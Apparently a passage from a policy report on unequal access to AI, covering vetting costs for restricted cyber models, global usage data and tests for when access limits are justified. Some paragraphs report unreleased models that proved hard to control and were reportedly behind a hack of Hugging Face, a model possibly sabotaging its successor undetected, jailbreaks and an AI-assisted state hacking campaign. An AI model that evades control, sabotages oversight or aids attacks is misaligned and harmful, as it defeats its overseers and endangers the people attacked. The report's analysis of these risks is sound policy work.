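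### What it costs to be vetted

Applying is free, so applicants' only costs come from meeting the requirements. Suppose a 10-person testing firm and a 10,000-person company both want the Red Team tier. The firm uses the route for smaller firms and has no certified testers, while the company already has certified testers and publishes an annual report. The number of certificates and the cap of 75 users come from Anthropic's rules, and all prices and hours are assumptions.

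| | 10-person firm | 10,000-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Two testers' certificates, at $2,000 each | $4,000 | $0 |
| Background checks and security keys, at $150 per user | $1,500 (10 users) | $11,250 (75 users) |
| Staff time, at $75 an hour | $6,000 (80 hours) | $15,000 (200 hours) |
| Total | $11,500 | $26,250 |
| Cost per employee | $1,150 | About $2.60 |
| Cost per approved user | $1,150 | $350 |

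The small firm pays over 400 times as much per employee as the large company, and about three times as much per approved user. The per-user comparison is fairer because most of the large company's staff would never use the model. The small firm's total falls to $9,500 if certificates cost $1,000 each and rises to $23,500 if they cost $8,000 each. A firm with a recent CVE credit could skip the certificates and spend $7,500.

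For a firm in a rich country with revenue of $1.5 million a year, $11,500 is less than 1% of revenue and probably worth paying. A 10-person firm in a poorer country might have revenue of $200,000 and staff who cost $10 an hour. Its staff time would cost only $800, but if certificates, keys and checks cost the same, the total would be $6,300, or about 3% of revenue. That is roughly four times the share the richer firm pays, because lower wages reduce the cost of staff time but not of the foreign exam.

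The ten-person software company that wants to test its own product could face a larger bill. If an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate costs $30,000, the company pays $3,000 per employee, compared with $3 at the large company. The programme adds no cost for the many firms that already hold the certificate because their customers demand it.

Individuals pay less to qualify but still need money. The programme excludes the Free plan, and Pro subscribers can use Mythos only by buying extra credits. At list prices, a job in which Mythos 5.2 reads five million tokens and writes half a million costs $60. Fable costs the same per token, so the charge isn't a cost of vetting, but it could still keep out an unpaid researcher who passes every check.

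### OpenAI's trusted access

In April, when Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme once they passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of its successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, announced in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

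The scheme is now part of a product range called Daybreak. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. It offers Daybreak Red, which covers more aggressive testing, only to approved businesses. Customers need another approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model. OpenAI states that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access, so a rich customer can't pay to skip the check.

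By late November, an individual with OpenAI's Blue approval got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but still faced the usual safeguards on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An individual approved for Anthropic's Defense tier could use its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic began with a short list of invited organisations and OpenAI with open applications, yet Anthropic now offers individual researchers newer abilities. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic also blocks some work in the Defense tier, and neither company has published a test of what an approved individual can do.

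The two companies also differ in how much they tell applicants beforehand. Anthropic lists acceptable certificates and target decision times. OpenAI's guidance describes what reviewers may ask about, such as the applicant's security work and identity, but gives no equivalent list. The lack of a list makes it harder for a small firm to judge whether applying is worth the time, though a flexible review may help an applicant whose experience doesn't fit a checklist.

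### Giving people the results without the model

Defenders often want a list of flaws and some fixes, and don't need to talk to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly, because a malicious user can push it towards an attack. If a product runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch, the user can't ask for an attack.

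Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through a tool called Claude Security, without going through the verification programme. They pay for the tokens and receive a severity rating and a proposed fix for each flaw found. The Enterprise plan is for larger organisations, so this access first reached customers who could probably have passed the vetting anyway.

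Restricted models could reach more users through other companies' products. Anthropic said in August that it was working with security vendors to build Mythos into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. It has since begun accepting applications for products that do only defensive work and keep customers from directing the model or seeing its raw output. One approved vendor could then serve thousands of clinics without each one applying, just as licensing the developer spares every user from applying. The clinics' access would depend on the vendor's prices and on whether it sells in their country.

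Anthropic also set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source security. Open-source code is free for anyone to use, and volunteers maintain much of it, so the credits can protect people who will never have a Claude account. They go to organisations that help maintainers fix flaws, starting with a small number of large pilot grants. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It also started a programme that sends models and engineers to the operators of power, water and transport systems.

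Scans alone won't make these systems safe. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and it conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A free scan that finds 50 flaws gives volunteer maintainers, who are already short of time, more work. The credits help most when they also pay for people or tools to write and test the fixes.

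### Nobody outside can see who was refused

Neither company's guidance includes the number of people or organisations that have applied, the number refused, or the countries they came from. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether people and organisations in poorer countries are refused more often or apply less. The only headcount for Mythos is the roughly 200 Glasswing members, a figure from June, before the three tiers existed.

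*Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* announces the closest thing to public data, a report on how companies are using the programme. Secure.com is a security vendor publicising its own acceptance, so it has little reason to look for firms that failed verification, and a survey of members would not include them.

The doctors' licensing compact publishes the share of applicants it turns down, the average wait and the number of licences issued, without naming anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the same figures by country, size of organisation and tier. They might reasonably withhold details that would help attackers choose a country to apply from, but a yearly refusal rate for each income group would give attackers very little help.

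## Other causes of unequal access to AI

Most people want an ordinary assistant with its safeguards on, and hardly any government requires companies to get a safety licence before offering one. China is the main exception. Yet people in rich countries use these assistants much more than people in poor ones, so licensing can't be the main cause of that gap.

### How uneven AI use is

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from anonymised data that devices send to Microsoft and scales it up to allow for phones and for differences in access to devices.

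The table compares the Global North (rich industrialised countries) with the Global South (mostly poorer ones). The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest figures from a Thai news report by RYT9 (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
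|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between their rates of use barely changed over the year, because use grew by about a quarter in both. These averages imply that the North has about 21% of the world's working-age people and 32% of its AI users, so most AI users already live in the South.

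The gaps between individual countries are much larger than the averages show. In early 2026 the rate was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 31.3% in the United States, 17.6% in India, 7.2% in Rwanda and 5.7% in Cambodia.

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on use of its assistant, Claude, divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. This is nearly the same as the third measure applied to Alta and Brea. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

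The two companies' figures are compatible. Microsoft counts anyone who uses AI, even someone who asked a free chatbot one question, while Anthropic measures the amount of use, so a programmer who works with Claude all day adds far more than an occasional user. The gap in heavy use of a leading assistant is therefore probably much larger than the gap in whether people use AI at all. The gap in heavy use doesn't appear to be closing. In January, Anthropic (2026) saw no evidence that low-use countries were catching up, and in March, Anthropic (2026) put the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, at 48%, up from 45%.

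These figures have serious weaknesses. Microsoft gives the same figure, 10.1%, for each of 12 West African countries, including Ghana and Niger, which suggests a regional estimate rather than 12 separate ones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain than the rest.

China affects the estimated North–South gap in AI use most, because it has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people. Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of China's working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025. CNNIC, the Chinese agency that surveys internet use, reported that 36.5% of the country's whole population were users in June 2025. Microsoft and CNNIC define users differently, but if CNNIC's figure is closer to the truth, the gap at that time was about five percentage points instead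 of ten.

### Electricity and internet access

About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South, according to Microsoft. Assuming everyone who uses AI is online, about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% of those in the South used AI in early 2026. If the South had the North's level of internet access and its internet users kept using AI at the same 23% rate, 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15.4%, which would close nearly half of the gap with the North.

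That estimate is probably too high. People who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those online, so a smaller share of them would use AI once connected. Microsoft also uses each country's internet access to scale its estimates, so some of the relationship comes from the method.

Some places lack the electricity and internet access that AI requires. An essay on African AI research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and that countries there had an average of 87 blackouts a year. Fewer than 13% of people in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic were online. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published in 2025, estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI, which removing a licence requirement would not provide.

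People who are online also need digital skills to use AI. In Microsoft's comparison, 70% of people in the Global North and 48% in the Global South have basic digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and institutions as constraints.

The kind of work people do also affects how much they use AI. American states have the same AI companies and mostly the same prices, yet their use of Claude varies widely. Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of that variation. Some of the gap in use between countries probably has the same cause, since a farmer with a phone may have full access to an assistant but little reason to use it.

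### Language

Countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft's 2025 report. AI models learn from text, so they work less well in these languages.

The growth of AI use in Japan and South Korea suggests that better language support can increase adoption. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, while the later GPT-4o scored 80% and 89%. GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 16.7% to 22.5% in Japan and from 25.9% to 37.1% in South Korea. These are relative increases of 34% and 43%, compared with 18% worldwide.

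Microsoft credits much of this growth to language, but the new models were also better at almost everything else, and some could make images. Japan still ranked 48th on Microsoft's list, just below South Africa, so language and wealth together leave a lot unexplained. In Kenya, only 8.7% of working-age people used AI even though English is an official language, so language can't be the main barrier, at least for educated Kenyans.

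### What a subscription costs

ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro have long cost $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. The table compares that annual price with income per person, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | Income per person (GDP) | $240 as a share of income | People using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 0.3% | 31.3% |
| India | $2,700 | 9% | 17.6% |
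| Rwanda | $1,000 | 24% | 7.2% |

The UN's Broadband Commission treats basic internet service as affordable if it costs less than 2% of income per person. A $20 subscription costs far more than that in India and Rwanda, and households have less to spend than GDP per person. Programmers who pay by the amount of text face the same problem, since the $60 job priced in the previous section would cost about three weeks of average income in Rwanda.

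Free versions let people try AI without paying, which may explain why India's rate of use is more than half that of the United States. Companies can also charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees a month (about $4.60), and in November it began offering new subscribers a free year. At the full price, the plan costs about 2% of India's income per person.

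The cost of a given AI ability also falls quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

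This makes it possible to express a gap in income as a delay. Income per person is about 86 times as high in the United States as in Rwanda. If the price of some ability is the same everywhere and falls 13-fold a year, it will take up the same share of income in Rwanda as it does in the United States today after

ln(86) / ln(13) ≈ 1.7 years,

or about 21 months. For India, where the income ratio is about 32, the delay is 16 months. Low income therefore delays affordable access far longer than the June export order did, or than the 30 days of testing that the White House framework allows.

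The calculation assumes that companies pass on their savings, but the $20 plans have improved rather than become cheaper. Even if prices fall as calculated, Rwanda won't have caught up after 21 months, because Americans will have moved on to something better. In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Leicht argued in May 2026 that falling costs will make this year's best abilities cheap next year, but not next year's best model. Every additional user of a model takes up scarce computing power, unlike an additional user of ordinary software. Leicht therefore expects companies to ration their newest models and customers with the most money to get them first, which could happen without any change in the law. Leicht also thinks the US government may restrict foreign access.

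### Countries that companies leave out

AI companies publish lists of the countries they serve. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. US sanctions leave the companies little choice about Iran and North Korea. Anthropic attributes its exclusions to legal, regulatory and security risks. In September 2025 it extended them to firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from places it doesn't serve.

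Changing these lists would not open China to American assistants. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, and since August 2023 it has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. This requirement is the closest any large country has come to a safety licence for ordinary assistants. Many Chinese companies have met it, as the fixed-cost model predicts for a market of more than a billion people. Companies might not do the same for a market the size of Rwanda's.

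People in excluded countries often turn to another supplier. Microsoft estimates that AI use rose by 31% in Iran and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and both were among the 15 economies where use grew fastest. Microsoft estimated in its January report that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot is free, had around half the market in Belarus and Cuba. The lists restrict which AI people can use, and people may get a weaker model or have to evade a block, but the lists don't seem to stop most of them from using AI.

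### Late launches in the European Union

Some of the people who have waited longest for particular AI products live in rich countries. The table lists four cases from the European Union.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | It was consulting privacy regulators |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Ireland's privacy regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts |
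| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Withheld | European regulation was unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition law could force it to weaken privacy and security |

Google and Meta were dealing mainly with privacy law, and Apple with the Digital Markets Act, which makes large technology companies open their products to competitors. None of them was waiting for a safety licence. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all the launches in the table.

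There is reason for some caution about the companies' explanations, because the companies were also campaigning against these laws. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said Apple's decision amounted to an admission that it was using AI to shut out competitors. But Ireland's regulator told Google in 2023 that the company had not provided enough information about privacy, so at least that delay was not only a negotiating tactic.

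Anthropic, for example, opened its Claude app to 95 countries in October 2023, many of them far poorer than the EU, but didn't launch it in the EU until May 2024. Such delays are probably not a major cause of unequal use, because several EU countries have high rates of use in Microsoft's figures. In early 2026 the rates were 48.4% in Ireland, 47.8% in France and 44.2% in Spain, all well above the American rate. Most Europeans could use some other assistant while they waited.

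AI use also differs among EU countries, although they share these laws. A working-age person in Ireland was 2.8 times as likely to use AI as one in Romania, where the rate was 17.5%. That ratio is larger than the one between North and South. As with medicines that share a single EU approval, the common rules can't explain such differences. Income alone can't explain them either, since Bulgaria is poorer than Romania but had a rate of 29.7%, close to Germany's.

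### Licences for chips

The United States has required a licence to ship its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates still has the highest rate of AI use in the world, because people can use a model over the internet wherever its chips are. Chip licences mainly affect companies that want to build models or run them locally.

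In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would also have required licences to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings points out that the rule exempted 18 close allies, none of them in Africa, and that African governments might have struggled to meet the licence conditions. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

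Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting computing power from data centres outside China. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

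This licence could reduce access in countries that it doesn't mention. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes Kimi. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. If the leading models improve at a steady pace, a model that is three months behind them at release will be nine months behind after half a year and 15 months behind after a full year. A Kenyan company that relies on Kimi would have an older model for longer, even though the company itself was not required to get a licence.

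The US government aims the rule at Chinese military and technological power, and it may want Chinese companies to release models more slowly. But slowing Moonshot's releases also delays them for users outside China.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute for models that a licence or a company makes unavailable, because people can use them without the developer's permission. Their quality is now close to that of the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

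The gap between open and closed models is wider for the abilities that companies restrict most. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A defender in a country that Anthropic's vetted programme doesn't reach can therefore use an open model comparable to the closed models of the previous spring. That is a much better substitute than a patient has when a new medicine is years away, but attackers may be using newer models.

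Running such a model is harder than downloading it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs $200,000 worth of chips, as much as 200 Rwandans earn in a year at the average income. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions. Only 1% had their own graphics chips, the kind that AI models run on, and 4% paid to rent them. The other 95% used laptops without such chips or free online tools with usage limits.

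Users can share the cost. Suppose a university buys the $200,000 machine, uses it for four years, and spends another $50,000 a year on electricity, cooling and staff. If 10,000 students each use it lightly, the total of $100,000 a year comes to $10 per student, or 1% of average income in Rwanda. A village school with 100 pupils would pay $1,000 a year per pupil for the same machine. The university would also need reliable power and someone able to repair the system, which are both scarce in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

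Most people will never run a large model themselves, but they can use one that a company hosts, either through a free chatbot such as DeepSeek's or by paying for the text they process. Brookings cites an estimate that in early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model cost about 3% as much to run as the leading closed models it rivalled. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. But hosted models require an internet connection, and the host can restrict access just as the developer of a closed model can.

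Smaller models can run on a laptop or phone, sometimes without an internet connection. The World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt affordable "small AI" to particular tasks and local languages instead of trying to build frontier models. A small model may be enough to translate a clinic's leaflets, but it won't replace a frontier model for finding flaws in a bank's software.

The supply of open models also depends on a few companies' decisions. Brookings notes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both moved away from openness. Anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep it, but nobody can force a company to release the next one.

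### A rough ranking of causes

No study separates the effects of all these causes, so the ranking below rests on judgement. It covers ordinary assistants with safeguards, not restricted abilities such as advanced hacking.

| Rank | Cause | Likely effect on today's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity and internet access | Up to half of the North–South gap in the share of people who use AI |
| 2 | Income, prices, skills and type of work | Most of the rest, and probably most of the gap in heavy use |
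| 3 | Language | Substantial in some countries, small in others |
| 4 | Companies' country lists and sanctions | Keep about a fifth of the world's people from leading American assistants, but many use other AI |
| 5 | Chip licences | Small so far, but could make open-weight models worse |
| 6 | Privacy and competition law | Delays of months to a year and a half, mainly in rich countries |
| 7 | Safety licences for models | Close to zero outside China |

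The top two causes, internet access and income, could easily change places. Low income is one reason people lack internet access, so any division of the gap between the two is partly arbitrary. For heavy use, income probably comes first. Estimates of how many Chinese people use AI also differ widely, and the size of the whole gap could change depending on which is right. The order of the fourth, fifth and sixth causes is little better than a guess.

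The low ranking of safety licences is more certain, because the gap in ordinary use already existed when almost no government required them. But vetting directly determines who can use the restricted hacking models, and a fast connection or a large budget doesn't help someone who fails it. The ranking would change if many countries began to require a separate licence for each new model, because developers might not find a market as small as Rwanda's worth the fee.

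## When a limit on access protects people and when it only excludes them

Vetting keeps many honest people from using the strongest hacking models. That may be justified if vetting stops attacks, but not if a lighter rule would stop the same attacks. Safety and access conflict only when a limit lowers risk and no narrower limit would lower it as much.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use a dangerous model and 20 of them mean harm. A ban keeps out all 20, along with 980 honest people. If checking each applicant would also stop all 20 but refuse only 50 honest people, the ban excludes the other 930 without making anyone safer. If the check would miss one attacker, somebody has to decide whether stopping that attacker is worth shutting out 930 honest people. The answer depends on how much damage one attacker can do, so a ban that is excessive for a hacking tool may be right for a model that can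 design a pathogen.

A defender and an attacker can send the same request, so Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A narrower margin would block fewer legitimate requests but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish a limit that protects people from one that only excludes them.

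1. **Does it reduce the harm?** A limit does little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. One of its criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and the same question can be asked of a limit.
2. **Is it the narrowest limit that does?** Alternatives include blocking one kind of request, checking users, or watching for abuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which costs users some privacy but lets them keep the model.
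3. **Does it end?** Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's estimate. A limit on a hacking ability that lasts much longer than that will mostly affect people who obey it.
4. **Can the people it shuts out appeal?** An appeal lets them correct a mistake, but only if they know the reason for the refusal.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends applying established information security principles to AI access, such as giving people no more access than they need and limiting how long they have it. It also questions whether the June executive order set a 30-day review because a cyber check needs that long or because the two sides could agree on that number.

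### Nationality against verified purpose

In the earlier example, 1,000 people want a dangerous model. Suppose that 100 are American and 900 are foreign. Two of the Americans and 18 of the foreigners are attackers, which is 2% of each group. The table compares four rules, assuming that a check on an applicant's purpose wrongly refuses one honest person in ten.

| Rule | Attackers kept out (of 20) | Honest people refused (of 980) |
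|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 18 | 882 |
| A lottery that refuses 90% of applicants | 18 | 882 |
| Purpose check that catches 80% of attackers | 16 | 98 |
| Purpose check that catches 90% of attackers | 18 | 98 |

The nationality rule does no better than a lottery, because nationality is unrelated to who is an attacker in this example. It stops 18 attackers only because it refuses nearly everybody. A purpose check that catches 90% of attackers gives the same protection and refuses 784 fewer honest people, so the nationality rule fails the second test. If the check catches only 80%, there is a real trade-off, because admitting those 784 people also means admitting two more attackers.

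Nationality becomes more useful for screening applicants if attackers are concentrated in certain countries or can fool a purpose check. A foreign intelligence service is best able to fool one, since it can set up a convincing security firm with certificates and a website. This is a good argument for extra checks on applicants from a few named countries. It is a weak reason to exclude all foreigners, partly because the service could get around that rule by setting up its firm in Delaware.

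### A model kept from everyone, and a model kept inside a company

If nobody uses a model, access to it isn't concentrated. The model also helps nobody, and it is safe as long as nobody steals a copy. But companies that withhold a model usually keep using it themselves.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

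Companies also leave models unreleased for ordinary reasons. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were heavily using a model the company had no plans to sell. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions.

Keeping a model inside the company does poorly on the first test because it does not remove the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded the general point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

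Dario Amodei had proposed a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes also requiring the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it that way. He argues that if a company doubts its monitoring would catch a model helping to make a bioweapon, it cannot trust the same monitoring to catch a model sabotaging its successor. Brinton makes a similar proposal in *If it's not safe for the public*.

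Patel's argument is strong if the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, since it can do that as easily inside a company as outside. The argument is weaker if the worry is misuse, because a few thousand known employees include far fewer people who want to poison others than hundreds of millions of customers do, so internal use can be safer than release. Patel partly allows for this, since companies could take time to build safeguards first, and releasing a version with more safeguards, such as Fable, would count as releasing the less restricted version, Mythos.

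A rule like this would also stop the gap from growing. Patel expects companies to lose interest in releasing their best models as progress speeds up, because release takes staff, legal work and extra training that could go into building the next one. Internal models currently have no release date, and outsiders can't appeal a decision they may not know about. Mills describes a narrower option, in which companies keep the model in-house but sell products built on it for fields such as science and mathematics.

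### Benefits in one country, costs in another

Suppose limiting access to a hacking model prevents $1 billion a year of damage in a rich country of 100 million people. The limit also costs a poor country of 20 million people $200 million a year, because banks there can't use the model to find their own flaws. Each amount comes to $10 a person. If average income is $80,000 a year in the rich country and $1,000 in the poor one, that is about 0.01% of a person's income in the rich country and 1% in the poor one.

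The limit reduces total harm, so it passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on whose losses count. If the rich country could pay a vetted firm $50 million to scan the poor country's banks, it could keep the limit's benefit and remove most of the cost. Otherwise, it could compensate the poor country for the full $200 million and still be $800 million ahead. Without scans or compensation, people in the poor country bear losses for the rich country's safety, under a rule made by a government they can't vote for.

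Even a limit that passes all four tests could be unfair in this way. It could be effective, narrow, temporary and open to appeal, and still put nearly all its burden on people who gain little from it.

### The case for limits: attacks cross borders

A limit on access to advanced AI may most benefit people in the countries it excludes. On 27 November 2026, customers of four Ghanaian banks reported trouble with mobile banking, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) in the Accra newspaper The New Statesman. The problems lasted several days. The central bank capped withdrawals from bank accounts and phone-based mobile money wallets. Ghana had 27.1 million active mobile money accounts in October, and people who couldn't use theirs turned to cash, according to the French-language edition of allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026).

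The central bank says customers' deposits were not compromised and the attacks are largely contained. Its governor spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work together, but the bank did not confirm that the attackers used AI. Saqib Nasir, who runs a payments company in Ghana, said in The New Statesman's *AI agents launch low-cost cyberattacks against financial systems* (2026) that anyone with a laptop, in any country, can use an agent to attack a bank for $200 a month.

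A bank in Accra therefore depends on the rules AI companies apply to customers everywhere. If a company in California denies an attacker in Eastern Europe access to its model, it may protect a Ghanaian trader who has never used the model.

Poor countries also have fewer people to repair the damage. Africa has fewer than 25,000 certified cybersecurity professionals, or fewer than one for every 40,000 people, according to Global Voices' *Why cybersafety matters in the African Union–European Union partnership* (2025). When criminals attacked South Africa's national health laboratory in June 2024, hospitals lost access to patient records and had to cancel surgeries (allAfrica, 2026). South Africa has one of the continent's strongest economies, and poorer countries would probably recover more slowly.

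Timing strengthens the case for limiting access. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of flaws and write the code to exploit them. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, attackers and maintainers would have found the same flaws at about the same time, and maintainers need weeks to write a fix and persuade people to install it. Withdrawing the model later would not have stopped attackers from using the flaws they had already found. Project Glasswing gave maintainers a head start.

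In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) opposed licensing and complained that governments representing 1.3 billion people were setting the rules for everyone. They also expected some of the worst effects of badly regulated AI to fall on the 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. If they are right about that, those countries need effective limits as well as a say in writing them.

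Reported cyber losses in Africa are alarming, but they don't measure how much limiting access to AI would help. The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) reports cyber losses of 209.7 million cedis from January to September 2026, more than nine times the total for 2025, although incidents rose only 7%. Across Africa, INTERPOL found AI in 55% of reported cybercrimes, and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). But 72% of the countries surveyed reported scam centres, and restricting the best hacking models won't stop scams, because scammers need a model that writes persuasive messages, which any ordinary assistant can do.

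### The case against: defenders wait and attackers don't

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the newsletter afrikacentrl welcomed it but asked who protects "Africa's digital infrastructure" if a coalition of US companies controls cybersecurity. The press later named 14 partner countries, none of them in Africa.

Opponents of access limits argue that these limits slow down defenders, who follow rules, more than attackers, who don't. RUSI, drawing on Anthropic's own report, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model with custom software around it. RUSI concludes that tools and operators' skill matter a great deal, so a skilled attacker can do a lot with a model that isn't the best.

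An example shows when limits leave defenders exposed. Suppose a bank's software has 100 flaws. An open-weight model can find 60 of them, and a restricted model can find the same 60 and 30 more. The bank fixes every flaw it finds. The table shows how many flaws an attacker could then use.

| The bank uses | Attacker has the open-weight model | Attacker has the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 90 |
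| The open-weight model | 0 | 30 |
| The restricted model | 0 | 0 |

If the limit works and attackers have only the open-weight model, the bank is as safe with that model as with the restricted one. The bank needs the restricted model only if an attacker has obtained something equally good, through a jailbreak, a theft or a government's own research. The limit also helps a bank that uses no model, because attackers can find 60 of its flaws instead of 90. In practice, two models, or even two runs of one model, find different flaws, so a bank with the open-weight model would still have some gaps.

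The example also suggests that the worst position is to have no tool, or nobody to use it. Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, writing on allAfrica, describes Africa's problem as one of readiness, and RUSI warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic measures such as better login checks and protection against phishing. A Ghanaian bank with two security staff would probably benefit more from hiring another two than from getting Mythos. That weakens the defender-gap argument for many organisations in poor countries, but not for the large banks, telecoms companies and national response teams that have the staff.

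RUSI's wider criticism has three parts:

- **Fragmentation.** Each company sets its own tiers, and each government makes its own demands. Researchers with "access" often don't know how much of a model they can see or test, and even the outside evaluators whose job is to check safety have no agreed standard for sufficient access.
- **Exclusion.** The June order showed that users in allied countries can lose a model overnight. RUSI expects governments to respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. It lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in South-East Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa.
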